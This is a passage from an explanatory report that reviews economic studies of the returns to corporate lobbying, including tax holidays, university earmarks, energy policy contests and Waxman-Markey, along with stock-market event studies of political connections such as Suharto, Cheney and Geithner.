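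| Lobbying measured | Instrument used | Tax saved per $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Total in 2003–2004 | No | $21.6 million |
| Total in 2003–2004 | Yes | $7.2 million |
| Increase over 2001–2002 | Yes | $32.4 million |

In the analysis of total lobbying, using the instrument cut the estimate by two-thirds, as expected if selection bias had inflated it. But even without the instrument, the estimate was a tenth of the famous ratio. Most of that gap must come from other differences in method, such as allowing for foreign taxes.

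All three figures are for the first $1 million. Chen and colleagues used the cube root of lobbying spending because the spending data were very skewed, and the cube root makes each further dollar count for less. In their model, a second $1 million increase would save only another $8.4 million. Using total lobbying, it would save about $1.9 million, not far above its cost. These lower figures depend on the cube root, so they are not evidence of how returns decline.

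Chen and colleagues call their estimates an upper bound. Their $32.35 million figure covers lobbying during only one two-year Congress, although earlier work may have helped to win the tax holiday, and it leaves out the routine cost of keeping up relationships with politicians. Both omissions understate the cost of winning the holiday. But the figure also includes spending on every other subject the companies lobbied on, which overstates that cost. The estimates are an upper bound only if the instrument is sound.

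### Is the instrument credible?

An instrument must have a clear effect on lobbying. The usual check is an F-statistic, which is higher when the instrument predicts lobbying more reliably. Chen and colleagues use a minimum of 8.94. Their instrument's F-statistic was 39.59 for total lobbying but only 2.79 for the increase in lobbying, so the $32.35 million estimate fails the test.

Chen and colleagues calculate each estimate by dividing the instrument's effect on repatriation by its effect on political spending. In every version, an ally one point more conservative was associated with repatriation lower by about 1% of assets, so the estimates differ only because the measures of spending differ. The effect on the increase in lobbying is poorly measured, and a small error in it can change the estimated saving enormously. Given its margin of error, the saving could be as low as about $15 million,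 with no clear upper limit. The versions that used donations and the number of tax-related lobbying reports passed the test, but they are not independent evidence because they rest on the same 1% result.

The ally's ideology must also have no connection with repatriation except through lobbying. Chen and colleagues identified allies from the period before the tax holiday became a realistic prospect, so companies are unlikely to have picked those allies in order to win the holiday. Industry is a more serious problem because the study does not control for it. Drug and technology companies brought home about half of all the money. If their favorite legislators tended to be more liberal than other companies' favorites, ideology would predict repatriation even if lobbying had no effect. Alexander and colleagues found that industry and company size were the two best predictors of repatriation.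 Chen and colleagues account for size only by measuring repatriation relative to assets.

It is also unclear how a company's own lobbying would increase its repatriation. If lobbying helped pass the law, it also helped companies that had not lobbied, and a comparison between companies cannot detect a benefit they all shared. At most, it could detect private advantages, such as influence over the law's detailed terms or better preparation to use it. We therefore cannot use the instrument to estimate what the campaign for the holiday was worth. The $7.2 million estimate is better supported than the $32.35 million one, but neither is a reliable benchmark for judging another company.

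### Lobbying and tax rates in general

A single tax holiday may be unusual, but *Lobbying and Taxes* (Richter, Samphantharak and Timmons, 2009) covers all US companies with public financial statements. It compares each company's lobbying spending with its effective tax rate, the share of profits paid in tax, the following year. Companies that spent more on lobbying later paid lower rates. For the average company that lobbied, a 1% increase in lobbying spending appeared to lower the rate by 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points.

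This effect is too large to hold for big increases in lobbying. Even at the low end of the estimate, a company that raised its lobbying by 70% would cut its tax rate by 35 percentage points, the entire federal rate at the time. For a company with $100 million in profits and $400,000 in lobbying, a 1% increase in lobbying, or $4,000, would save at least $500,000 in taxes. That is $125 for each extra dollar spent on lobbying.

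Because the lobbying came before the lower taxes, it is less likely that low taxes caused the lobbying, but something else could have caused both. For example, a company expanding abroad might hire lobbyists this year and pay a lower tax rate next year because more of its profits come from low-tax countries. The study is better evidence that lobbying and low taxes go together than of how much tax a dollar of lobbying saves.

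### If returns are so high, why do companies spend so little?

If another dollar of lobbying really brought in $220, or even $32, companies should keep spending until the gains ran out. In 1972, the economist Gordon Tullock similarly asked why campaign donations were so small. Campaigns then cost about $200 million, while hundreds of billions of dollars depended on government decisions.

*Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) found that companies still gave little compared with what they stood to gain from government. In 2000, defense companies and people associated with them gave $13.2 million to candidates and parties, while the government bought about $134 billion in defense goods and services. Sugar is a more extreme case. Earlier research suggested that without $192,000 of the industry's donations in 1985, the House would have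 voted to end a subsidy worth about $1.1 billion a year. Over five years, the subsidy was worth more than $26,000 for each of those dollars. Yet 40% of Fortune 500 companies had no political action committee, and only 4% of committees' donations to congressional candidates were near the legal limit.

Ansolabehere and colleagues reviewed nearly 40 studies of donations and votes in Congress and argue that donations seldom buy votes. In about three-quarters of the tests, donations had no statistically significant effect or were associated with less support for the donor's position. They also point out that most campaign money came from individuals, who gave about $115 each on average. They think people give to campaigns much as they give to charity, because they care about the cause or enjoy taking part.

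That explanation works less well for companies. Ansolabehere and colleagues suggest that companies may get modest favors at a reasonable return of perhaps 20%, or may be paying for access to legislators. Companies may also want to help elect politicians who already agree with them, and some executives may enjoy mixing with politicians.

The puzzle applies to lobbying too, although companies and other groups spent about $3 billion on it in 1997–1998, ten times what political action committees gave to candidates. More than half of the multinationals that Chen and colleagues examined reported no lobbying spending in 2003–2004, even though all of them had a political action committee and could have used the tax holiday.

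Some companies may have chosen to let others pay for the campaign. The entry costs that Kerr and colleagues describe may have deterred companies that had never lobbied. Companies that already lobbied may have expected little gain from spending more, even if their initial spending had brought large gains.

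## Estimates that try to isolate the effect of lobbying

Researchers have tried several ways to estimate how much of companies' gains is due to lobbying. The more careful estimates suggest that companies get back a few dollars, on average, for each dollar they spend on lobbying, and perhaps only one dollar for the last dollar they spend. Most of these estimates depend heavily on a mathematical model, and studies of companies' market value have often found no gain.

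### University earmarks

The effect of lobbying is easier to study in universities than in companies. In the late 1990s, universities lobbied Congress mainly for earmarks, which are lines in a spending bill that give money to a named institution's project, so most of their lobbying had one aim and its success could be measured in dollars. Universities also cannot fund political action committees, so there are almost no donations to separate from the lobbying. *Academic Earmarks and the Returns to Lobbying* (de Figueiredo and Silverman, 2002) compared the lobbying and earmarks of 2,382 institutions from 1997 to 1999.

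Universities that lobbied spent an average of $125,726 a year and received $1.92 million in earmarks, or about $15 for each dollar spent. But lobbying seemed to bring in money only if the university's own senator or representative sat on an appropriations committee, which writes the spending bills. The average university that lobbied gained $20 to $36 per dollar spent if it had a member on the House committee, and $11 to $17 if it had one on the Senate committee. Without either, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

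The return also fell quickly as spending rose. In one version of the estimate, the return for a university with a member on the House committee was $275 per dollar at $7,442 of lobbying a year and $21 per dollar at $125,726. An additional dollar brought $1.29 with a member on the House committee and $1.00 with one on the Senate committee. This low return on additional spending may partly explain why organizations with high average returns do not spend more, but it does not explain why 95% of the universities with a committee member did not lobby at all.

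The marginal figures depend on the assumption that each doubling of lobbying adds the same amount of earmarks. The published version, *Academic Earmarks and the Returns to Lobbying* (de Figueiredo and Silverman, 2006), reports that 10% more lobbying brought 2.8% more earmarks to universities represented by a House committee member and 3.5% more to those represented by a Senate one. For the average university that lobbied in the earlier data, that would mean $54,000 to $67,000 in additional earmarks for about $12,600 of extra lobbying, or $4 to $5 per extra dollar.

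To deal with selection bias, the 2002 version uses two instruments. One is the university's overhead rate, the percentage that the government adds to a research grant for running costs. A high rate gives a university more reason to seek grants and more money to lobby with, and legislators are unlikely to know the rate. The other is the university's lobbying in the previous year, on the grounds that requests do not carry over from one year to the next. This instrument is weaker because a university with an unusually persuasive president might lobby heavily and win earmarks every year. De Figueiredo and Silverman also cite a lobbyist who claimed in marketing material that winning an earmark takes one to two years. If so, last year's lobbying could affect this year's earmarks directly.

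An earmark is also not profit. A university that receives $1 million to build a laboratory has to build the laboratory.

### Committee seats as an instrument

Changes in committee membership sometimes had large effects. When North Carolina lost its seat on the Senate committee after the 1998 election, its universities lobbied more but their earmarks fell by half. Arizona gained a seat, and its universities' earmarks rose 41% while their lobbying stayed level. But Arkansas lost its seat and received more in earmarks.

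Huneeus and Kim (2018), in *The Effects of Firms' Lobbying on Resource Misallocation*, used changes in politicians' committee assignments as an instrument for lobbying by American public companies. They connected each company to the politicians whose districts were near its headquarters, and measured how much each congressional committee mattered to the company by how it had handled bills the company had lobbied on before. If a nearby politician joins a committee that matters to a company, lobbying becomes more valuable and the company should do more of it. A bank, for example, would have more reason to lobby if its local representative joined the committee that handles banking bills.

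They found that 10% more lobbying led to 3% more revenue. The main assumption, that companies cannot influence committee assignments, seems reasonable for most companies. But the instrument must also affect revenue only through lobbying, which is harder to believe. De Figueiredo and Silverman found that members of the appropriations committees sent extra money to universities in their districts and states even if the universities did not lobby. A local politician's new seat could help a company in the same way, and the estimated effect of lobbying would then include the effect of the politician's own efforts.

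The size of the effect is another reason for doubt. In Lincoln's study of long-lived public companies, those that lobbied averaged $8.7 billion in sales and spent about $1.9 million a year on lobbying. The estimated effect implies that such a company would gain about $260 million in revenue by spending $190,000 more on lobbying, or nearly $1,400 per dollar. Even if only 5% of that revenue were profit, the company would gain $68 for each extra dollar, and it would be strange for it not to spend more.

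The estimated effect was also about ten times larger with the instrument than with a plain regression. Correcting for selection bias should lower the estimate, as it did for Chen and colleagues. It could raise the estimate if, for example, companies lobby more when their sales are under threat, but a tenfold increase suggests that the instrument may be capturing the effect of something other than lobbying.

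Huneeus and Kim's 2018 draft put the loss of American productivity from lobbying at 22%. The 2021 version, *The Effects of Firms' Lobbying on Resource Misallocation*, estimates that eliminating lobbying would raise productivity by 6%, and its abstract no longer mentions the effect on revenue.

### A contest over energy policies

Good instruments are hard to find, so some economists instead model how companies decide to lobby and choose the version of the model that best fits the data. Kang did this for the 538 energy policies from 2007 and 2008.

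Congress enacted 23% of the policies on which all four of Kang's industry groups lobbied, and fewer than 1% of the others. Using this comparison to measure the effect of lobbying would have been misleading, because groups may lobby most on policies that already have a good chance of passing. Tracking bills instead of policies would also have caused errors, because policies move between bills. In 2008, a tax credit for solar power failed as part of an energy bill and then became law as part of the financial industry's bailout.

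In Kang's model, the coal, oil and gas, nuclear and renewable groups each decide whether to lobby on a policy, which has a fixed entry cost. Those that take part then choose how much to spend, knowing who else is lobbying. The chance that the policy becomes law is

(π + F) ÷ (1 + F + A)

where π is its chance without any lobbying, F is the effect of the groups in favor and A is the effect of those against. To calculate F, each supporter's spending in dollars is raised to the power of 0.29, and the total is multiplied by 0.00000673. The calculation of A is the same for opponents, except that the multiplier is 0.000163. Because the power is well below one, doubling a group's spending increases its effect by only about 22%.

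On average, lobbying changed a policy's chance of becoming law by an estimated 0.05 percentage points, partly because opposing groups canceled out some of each other's work. A group that spent $3 million could change the chance by at most 1.2 points, and only if it lobbied alone against a policy that was otherwise certain to pass. The margin of error on that figure includes zero.

Lobbying can still pay because the policies are worth so much. If a policy would cost a group $500 million, reducing its chance by 1.2 points is worth $6 million, twice the $3 million the group spent. If a supporter stood to gain $500 million, spending the same $3 million would raise the policy's chance by at most 0.05 points, worth at most $250,000. Supporters should therefore spend much less. The renewable group spent an average of $66,000 per policy, which would raise the chance by up to 0.017 points, worth up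 to $85,000.

Across all the policies, the four groups' average returns were 137% to 152% after costs, so a group that spent a dollar got back that dollar plus about $1.40 to $1.50. The margins of error run from 73% to 319%. Kang (2015), in *Lobbying can have a small effect on policy enactment*, puts the policies' total value to the major oil companies at more than $400 billion, compared with $160 million in lobbying. Dividing the first figure by the second would give a benefit ratio of 2,500 to 1, far above the estimated return.

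The returns depend on an assumption that is easy to miss. Kang could not observe how much anyone spent on a particular policy or, in most cases, what it was worth to them. The model assumes that each group kept spending until its last dollar brought back exactly one dollar. For a group lobbying alone for an unlikely policy, this nearly fixes the answer:

average gain per dollar = marginal gain per dollar ÷ 0.2885 = $1 ÷ 0.2885 ≈ $3.47

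Subtracting the dollar spent leaves a return of 247%, and entry costs reduce it further. The power of 0.29 comes from the data, but the marginal return of one dollar rests on the assumption that companies spend the right amount on lobbying. If they spend too much or too little, the estimated return will be wrong.

Kang checked part of the model against federal spending. For policies that directly affected the renewable group, the model estimated an average value of $770 million. Of the 27 policies with a stated amount of federal spending, 22 were for renewables, and the average amount was $736 million. The similarity of the two averages is encouraging, although federal spending on an industry is not the same as its profit.

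Kang also points out that the data start when someone introduces a policy in Congress. Lobbyists may do some of their most valuable work earlier, by getting a proposal written or keeping it out of every bill. A ban on lobbying could therefore change laws substantially, even though the measured effects are small.

### The Waxman-Markey climate bill

The Waxman-Markey bill would have limited greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits to emit them. The House passed it in 2009, but it failed in the Senate the following year. The economists Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode studied the lobbying on this bill and found a much larger effect than Kang did for the average policy.

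Meng and Rode first estimated how the bill would change each company's value, using share prices and a prediction market. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a contract's price reflects how likely traders think the event is. If the chance of a climate law rises by 10 percentage points and a company's shares fall by 1% relative to the market, investors seem to expect the law to reduce the company's value by about 10%. Meng and Rode then compared these estimates with lobbying spending on the bill, from records for mid-2009 to the end of 2010, and used a contest model to calculate the effect of lobbying.

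The working paper estimated that companies' average returns were more than 400% and that lobbying lowered the bill's chance of passing by up to 12 percentage points. The abstract of the published version, by Meng and Rode, gives 13 points and does not mention the 400% return. *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*, from EPIC, an energy institute at the University of Chicago, puts the bill's chance at 55% without lobbying and 42% with it. Companies that expected to gain from the bill spent more than those that expected to lose, but their lobbying was less effective. emLab, Meng's research group, notes that both sides' returns diminished as they spent more.

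Kang also found that opponents were more effective. One reason may be that a bill's supporters must win at every stage, from the committee to the president's signature, while opponents can stop it at any one of them. But the agreement between the studies is weaker than it looks, because the difference disappeared when Kang used another formula for the chance of enactment.

The 13-point effect is about 240 times Kang's average effect. Both results could be right, since most of Kang's policies were minor and more than 70% never left committee, while Waxman-Markey was a major bill that came close to passing. But one bill is a small basis for estimating returns, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the lobbying. EmLab's *Political lobbying and climate policy* lists other common explanations for the bill's failure, including the death of Senator Ted Kennedy, which cost the Democrats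 their filibuster-proof majority, and President Obama's decision to put health care first. Spending on the bill is also uncertain, because US lobbying reports do not divide spending by subject.

### Option prices before an election

Companies may also lobby to protect themselves against policy changes, in which case the benefit would be lower risk. In *Mitigating Policy Uncertainty* (2025), Buzard, Canen and Saiegh measured this using the prices of stock options before the 2020 presidential election. An option gives its owner the right to buy or sell a share at a set price by a set date, and it costs more when investors expect the share price to move a lot.

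If investors expect the election to cause a single jump in the share price, then

expected variance = ordinary variance + (election variance ÷ trading days left)

The jump makes up a larger part of the expected variance for an option that expires in 30 days than for one that expires in 60. Buzard and colleagues compared the two to estimate how large a jump investors expected. Investors seemed to expect a bigger jump for the toy maker Mattel, which reported no lobbying, than for its competitor Hasbro, which spent $400,000.

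Across 2,492 public companies, the average expected jump was about 2.3% for those that lobbied and 3.3% for the rest. After adjustments for size, industry and other differences, the gap was 0.35 to 0.66 percentage points, or 12% to 22% of the average. The 2016 election gave similar results.

The largest of these estimates comes from a model that also predicts which companies lobby. The model has no instrument, so it relies on assumptions about how unmeasured factors are distributed. Buzard and colleagues got consistent results with other methods, including one that used past lobbying as an instrument. That instrument has the same weakness as in the earmark study, because a company with steady customers might have lobbied for years and also had little to fear from the election.

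Buzard and colleagues then built a model of why so few companies lobby. In it, a company that spends l dollars gains

(φ × l)^0.34 − l − fixed cost

where φ measures how much the company can get from lobbying. Doubling its spending raises the benefit by only about 26%. The fixed cost is about $12,500, and φ varies enormously. If one company's φ is a standard deviation higher than that of an otherwise similar company, it will spend about five times as much and get about five times the benefit.

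In the model, the benefits of lobbying exceeded the costs for about a third of companies. This is limited evidence that lobbying pays, because the model assumes that companies lobby only if it pays, and 32% of them lobbied. The model would produce a similar estimate even if many of the companies that lobbied were wasting their money.

As in Kang's model, companies spend until the last dollar brings back one dollar. The average benefit is therefore about $3 per dollar, before the fixed cost. A company that spent $50,000 in a quarter would gain about $149,000, leaving roughly $86,000 after all its costs. The fixed cost may partly reflect the disclosure rules, because it is inferred from the smallest amounts that companies spend, and companies do not report exact figures below $5,000. However, Buzard and colleagues note that one Washington lobbying firm gives $15,000 as a common minimum fee.

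Several of these studies find that 10% more lobbying increases the outcome they measure by about 3%. The agreement is mostly superficial because the outcomes are so different. A 3% increase in earmarks might be worth $58,000 to a university, while a 3% increase in revenue could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars to a large company.

### Studies that find no gain or a loss

Several large studies have found that companies that lobby have lower market values than similar companies that do not, the opposite of what we might expect if lobbying is profitable. In a 2013 study of 1,114 large and midsized American companies from 1998 to 2008, the management scholars Michael Hadani and Doug Schuler found that companies that spent more on lobbying and donations, or had more former officials on their boards, tended to have lower market values.

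Hadani and Schuler (2025), in *But the Emperor has no clothes!*, tested a narrower idea long taught in business schools, that political activity pays best when combined with a company's ordinary investments. An example is lobbying on drug approval while developing drugs. Among more than 2,200 companies from 1998 to 2018, most combinations made no difference to market value or reduced it. A few were linked to small gains, especially hiring former officials while investing in research. These results are better evidence about such combinations than about lobbying itself.

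Lee and Lincoln (2020), in *Is Lobbying Valuable?*, found a similar pattern for lobbying alone. Tobin's Q, which compares a company's market value with the cost of replacing its assets, averaged 1.85 for companies that lobbied and 2.85 for those that did not. Much of that gap must reflect other differences, since companies that lobby tend to be larger and older. But the relationship stayed negative when Lee and Lincoln compared each company with itself over time. It was also negative when they calculated the range of effects consistent with the data, allowing for unmeasured reasons to lobby.

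One explanation is that managers lobby for their own benefit, for instance to get a government job later or to support a personal cause with the company's money. Outside lobbyists also have their own interests and may encourage a client to keep lobbying after the need has passed.

Private motives could explain why some companies waste money on lobbying, but the amounts are too small to explain a much lower market value. The companies that lobbied in Lee and Lincoln's data had an average market value of $15.3 billion. If a company of that size wasted $1.9 million on lobbying every year forever, the loss would be worth $19 million today at a discount rate of 10%, or about 0.1% of its market value. Managers who waste money on lobbying may also waste it elsewhere, in which case lobbying would be a sign of poor management and have little effect of its own. These studies do not test that directly.

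The results may also depend on the measure used. Suppose a company is worth $2 billion and has $1 billion in assets, so its Tobin's Q is 2. It lobbies successfully for a tax credit and builds a $500 million factory, and its value rises to $2.6 billion. Its shareholders are better off, but its Tobin's Q has fallen to 1.7.

Studies of market value could not detect the returns that Kang estimated, because a 150% return on $1.9 million would be less than $3 million, or about 0.02% of the average company's value. A finding of no effect on market value is therefore consistent with lobbying earning a high return on what companies spend, but it counts against the idea that lobbying usually makes companies much more valuable.

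The evidence is also more mixed than these studies suggest. Lee and Lincoln report that most earlier research found a positive link between political activity and company value, although much of it concerned donations or personal connections. *Corporate political activity, public policy uncertainty, and firm outcomes* (2016), a meta-analysis of 93 American studies and books, describes the findings as contradictory and examines policy uncertainty as one reason political activity does not always pay. Hadani is one of its three authors, so the meta-analysis is not fully independent of the negative studies.

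Positive results can also mislead, because higher share returns may not be a gain from lobbying. *Corporate climate lobbying* reports that companies spending more to oppose climate policy earned higher share returns, probably because investors saw them as riskier and required higher returns to hold their shares.

### What counts as an ordinary return

The table includes the tax studies for comparison. Only some of these figures can be compared with each other, because they measure different things.

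| Study | Outcome | Result | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander and colleagues | Tax saved in the 2004 holiday | $220 per dollar | Benefit ratio |
| Chen and colleagues | Tax saved in the 2004 holiday | $7 to $32 per dollar | Average return on the first $1 million |
| Richter and colleagues | Tax rate in the following year | 0.5 to 1.6 points lower for 1% more lobbying | Correlation |
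| De Figueiredo and Silverman | Earmarks, with a committee member | $11 to $36 per dollar | Average return |
| De Figueiredo and Silverman | Earmarks, with a committee member | $1.00 to $1.29 per extra dollar | Marginal return |
| Huneeus and Kim | Company revenue | 3% more for 10% more lobbying | Marginal effect on revenue, not profit |
| Kang | Expected value of energy policies | 137% to 152% after costs | Average return, with the marginal return assumed |
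| Meng and Rode | Expected effect of one climate bill | More than 400% | Average return |
| Buzard and colleagues | Expected share-price jump at an election | 12% to 22% smaller | Correlation, adjusted for selection |
| Buzard and colleagues | Benefit in their model | About $3 per dollar before the fixed cost | Average return, with the marginal return assumed |
| Hadani and Schuler | Market value and profitability | Mostly no effect or negative | Correlation |
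| Lee and Lincoln | Tobin's Q | Negative | Correlation, adjusted for selection |
| *Corporate climate lobbying* | Share returns | Higher for opponents of climate policy | Correlation |

For an American company that already lobbies, an average gain of about $1 to $5 per dollar spent could reasonably count as ordinary. The low end is breaking even, which allows for the studies that find no benefit, and the high end is roughly the Waxman-Markey estimate. The last dollar spent probably returns little more than a dollar, although two of the three studies behind that figure assumed it. The earmark study shows that an organization with an ally in the right position can gain much more, so a return of $20 per dollar would be a reason to check the organization's connections before suspecting anything else.

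This range applies to averages over many attempts, including failures. In the $500 million example, the group's $3 million makes no difference about 99 times in 100. The other time, it saves the group 167 times what it spent. An observer who saw an AI-run company earn a 167-to-1 return once could not tell whether it was unusually good at lobbying or just lucky.

A longer record would help only if the company's advantage were large. In Kang's data, Congress enacted 8.4% of policies. If the policies the company supported would have passed at that rate anyway, an observer would need to follow more than 4,000 of them to reliably detect an advantage of 1.2 percentage points by the usual statistical standards. Detecting an advantage of 10 points would take about 75 policies.

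## Stock-market studies of political connections

Investors have money at stake when they estimate what a company gains from its political connections, and share prices reflect their estimates within hours or days of the news. In the United States, the estimates range from nothing for ties to Vice President Dick Cheney to about 12% of a company's value for ties to Timothy Geithner, who became Treasury Secretary during the 2008 financial crisis. Studies of lobbying itself find effects of less than 2%, and it is harder to tell whether lobbying caused them.

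### How an event study works

An event study measures how far a share moved on some piece of news, beyond what the wider market would explain. The researcher first takes the share's daily returns from a period before the news, often about a year, and fits a line:

share's return = α + β × (market's return) + error

Here β is how strongly the share usually responds to the market, and α is its average daily return when the market is flat. The researcher then uses the line to predict the share's return on the day of the news and subtracts the prediction:

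abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market's return)

Suppose α is zero and β is 1.5. If the market rises 2% and the share rises 5%, the line predicts a rise of 3%, so the abnormal return is 2%. "Abnormal" means only that the market's movement does not explain it. Because news can leak early or investors can take time to react, researchers usually add up the abnormal returns over several days, called the event window.

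The last step is to check whether chance could explain the total. If a share's abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points a day, a 2% move in one day is ordinary. But chance would very rarely produce an average move of 2% across 100 unrelated companies with that much variation, because the standard deviation of their average is only 0.2 points. Companies in the same industry tend to move together, so the true margin of error is wider.

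The news also has to be a surprise, because prices already reflect what investors expect (Milyo 2012, *Stock Market Reactions to Political Events*). If investors thought an appointment was 75% likely, the announcement would move the price by only a quarter of what the appointment is worth.

### Rumors about Suharto's health

Suharto had ruled Indonesia for decades, and many businesses depended on his favor. Between 1995 and 1997, rumors that he was ill reached the Jakarta stock exchange six times. *Estimating the Value of Political Connections* (Fisman, 2001) used these episodes to compare 79 companies belonging to the country's largest business groups. A Jakarta consulting firm had scored each group from 1 to 5 for how much its profits depended on political connections, and the companies of Suharto's children scored 5.

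In all six episodes, the more dependent companies did worse. Each step up the scale lowered a company's return by 0.24 to 0.95 percentage points. Fisman also checked whether these companies simply reacted more to any bad news. They did not fall more than others after Indonesia floated its currency in August 1997, or on days after large drops in American shares.

A rumor only raises the chance that a ruler will go, so these falls understate what the connections were worth. To estimate the full value, Fisman used the fact that the gap between companies widened when the whole market fell further. In the fitted equation, each 1% fall in the market added 0.28 points to the gap per step. Investment bankers in Jakarta most often guessed that the market would drop 20% if Suharto died suddenly, which gives

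0.19 + 0.28 × 20 ≈ 5.8 points per step

The most dependent companies are four steps above the least dependent, so they would have lost about 23 percentage points more. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the data, since the gap across all four steps was only about 3.8 points in the worst of the six episodes. Suharto's actual fall in May 1998 cannot be used to test the estimate, because riots, a collapsing currency and an international rescue package moved prices at the same time.

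### Politicians' companies and hometowns

Indonesia was an extreme case, so other researchers looked for connections in many countries. Faccio (2006), in *Politically Connected Firms*, examined companies in 47 countries whose controlling shareholders or top officers had ties to the government or parliament. Such ties were more common in countries that had more corruption or restricted foreign investment. They were also more common in countries with more transparent political systems, perhaps because ties are easier to find there. When a company announced a new connection, its value rose significantly.

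The rise was particularly strong when the person became prime minister, according to a summary in *The Cost of Political Connections*. An earlier version of the research, Faccio's *Politically connected firms* (2002), covered 42 countries and found that connected companies borrowed more easily, paid less tax and had larger market shares, which probably partly explains the rise. These benefits were generally greater in more corrupt countries.

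Because companies may choose when to form a connection, a politician's unexpected death, which they don't choose, is a better test of what the connection is worth. *Sudden Deaths* studied such deaths around the world since 1973 and found that companies based in the politician's hometown lost 1.7% of their value. Their sales then grew more slowly and they had less access to credit, which suggests that investors were right to expect a loss.

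American evidence also suggests that ties to a home-state politician affect a company's value, but it is less clear about campaign donations. Milyo reviews a study of the sudden death in 1983 of Senator Henry Jackson of Washington State, a senior member of the committee that oversees the military. Companies in Washington lost about 2% of their market value, and those in Georgia, the home of the senator next in line, gained about 1%. The share prices of companies linked to either senator only by campaign donations did not move. But *The Value of Corporate Political Connections* (2018), which used the sudden deaths of many members of Congress, found that donors lost 0.60% within a week. A study of one death would probably not have detected an effect that small. A donation may also be a sign of an existing relationship, in which case the donation did not create the value that was lost.

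### Cheney and Geithner

Fisman, Fisman and colleagues (2012), in *Estimating the value of connections to Vice-President Cheney*, studied companies whose board members had ties to Cheney. They examined news of his heart attacks and his surprise selection as the vice-presidential candidate, as well as changes in the odds of a Bush victory and of war in Iraq. In every case the value of the ties was "precisely estimated as zero", so a lack of data does not explain the result.

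Geithner's nomination had the opposite result. News that Barack Obama would nominate him leaked at about 3 p.m. on Friday, November 21, 2008. *The value of connections in turbulent times* (Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues, 2016) studied 603 financial companies. It counted each company's meetings with Geithner in 2007 and 2008, when he ran the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, and the charity and business boards he shared with its executives.

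The government rescued Citigroup, the bank with the most connections to Geithner, on the Sunday between the leak and the official announcement. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore dropped Citigroup and the companies whose shares had moved most closely with it, which removed the country's largest banks.

Among the remaining companies, those that had met with Geithner gained 55% over the next eleven trading days, counting the last hour of that Friday, while the others gained 18%. Much of the 37-point gap arose because shares were rising sharply and the connected companies usually moved more than the market did. This is why an event study must subtract the returns predicted from the market's movement. After that subtraction, the gap was about 16 points.

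The connected companies were also larger, so Acemoglu and colleagues compared each one with a weighted mix of unconnected companies whose shares had moved like its own over the previous year. The connected companies beat these mixes by 6% by the end of the first full day and by about 12% after ten days. To test whether chance could explain this, the economists drew 5,000 random groups of unconnected companies and repeated the calculation. For the first full day, 95% of those groups had results between −6.8% and 3.6%.

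An ordinary regression would have produced many false positives. Acemoglu and colleagues ran one on 100 days without important news about Geithner and found a statistically significant effect of his connections on 17 of them, compared with the five that chance should produce. With the matching method, they found a significant effect on five days.

Only 12 companies with recorded meetings remained in the main comparison. Without one of them, the investment firm Blackstone, the first-day result was no longer reliable in the ordinary regressions, although it held in the matched comparison. Other evidence supports the result. The cost of insuring connected companies' debt against default fell after the nomination, and their shares dropped in January 2009 when Geithner's tax problems threatened the nomination. Investors almost certainly valued the connections, but 12% is a rough estimate of how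 much.

### Why the results differ by country and moment

A connection is worth more when the official can make decisions alone. Suharto could award licenses and contracts with few checks. An American Treasury Secretary normally lacks that power, and Acemoglu and colleagues found no gain for connected companies when presidents nominated Paul O'Neill, John Snow, Henry Paulson or Jack Lew. Shares in Goldman Sachs fell by more than the market when Paulson, its chief executive, was nominated. But the Treasury had more discretion than usual in late 2008, because Congress had just created a $700 billion rescue fund and the Treasury decided which banks received money from it under criteria few outsiders understood.

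This explanation fits the evidence, but it rests on one crisis and one nominee. Cheney also differs from Geithner in other ways, since a vice president has little direct power over particular companies, and a shared board seat may be a weaker tie than regular meetings.

The figures for Indonesia and the United States are also less comparable than they look. Acemoglu and colleagues cite Fisman as finding that connections to Suharto made up 23% of companies' value on average. But Fisman estimated a 23-point gap between the most and least dependent companies, an estimate that depends on the bankers' guess.

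### A trade pact and an ethics law

Lobbying is harder to study this way because companies do it every year, so news about it is rarely a surprise. Two studies used political changes that made past lobbying less valuable.

When Donald Trump unexpectedly won the 2016 presidential election, the United States had signed but not ratified the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement with eleven other countries. Trump opposed the agreement. *The Returns to Lobbying on Trade Policy* (2025) found that companies that had advocated it lost 1.68% of their share value after he won. Companies whose lobbying had received prominent news coverage lost more.

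The companies that wanted the agreement presumably expected to profit from it, and they would have lost those profits even if they had never lobbied. The election also changed expectations about tariffs and taxes. The 1.68% is therefore better evidence of what the trade policy was worth to these companies than of what their lobbying was worth.

The other change was the Honest Leadership and Open Government Act of 2007, which Congress passed after a bribery scandal involving the lobbyist Jack Abramoff. It banned gifts from lobbyists, made former officials wait longer before lobbying and required more frequent reports. *How Does Lobbying Regulations Affect the Stock Prices of Firms That Lobby* covers 482 companies that had lobbied since 2003. Their shares fell by about 0.7%, relative to the market, in the three days around the day the president signed the law, and by up to 1.4% over 21 days.

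These falls are weak evidence by themselves. After allowing for differences such as size and share price, the study found no significant gap between companies that had lobbied and those that had not. The House had passed the bill in July, so the signature on September 14 should not have surprised investors much. The first signs of the financial crisis had also appeared that summer. The study also converts the three-day fall into an annual rate of more than 55%, which is misleading because the fall happened only once.

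The better evidence is that share prices fell further at companies that spent more on lobbying relative to their assets, even after the adjustments. For a company with the average ratio, lobbying was associated with an extra fall of about 0.3% over eleven days. But spending predicted the falls only in 2006 and made no clear difference in the other four years, which would be odd if lobbying gave companies a lasting advantage.

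Changes in campaign-finance law had even less effect on share prices. Milyo describes two studies that found no reaction in the shares of big donors when Congress banned unlimited gifts to parties in 2002, or in those of large companies when the *Citizens United* decision allowed unlimited independent spending in 2010.

### From percentages to dollars

For a company worth $10 billion, a loss of 1.68% is

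$10 billion × 0.0168 = $168 million

The companies that lobbied in Lincoln's study spent an average of about $1.9 million a year, so this $168 million loss equals about 88 years of typical lobbying. But a share price reflects all the profits investors expect in the future, so the loss has to be converted to an annual amount to compare it with a yearly budget. At a discount rate of 10%, $168 million is worth the same as $16.8 million a year forever, or about nine times the average annual lobbying budget. That figure mostly reflects the trade policy and is not a return on lobbying.

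| News | Companies affected | Change in value | For a $10 billion company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geithner's nomination, first full day | Financial companies that had met with him | 6% gain | $600 million |
| Sudden death of a politician, worldwide | Companies based in the hometown | 1.7% loss | $170 million |
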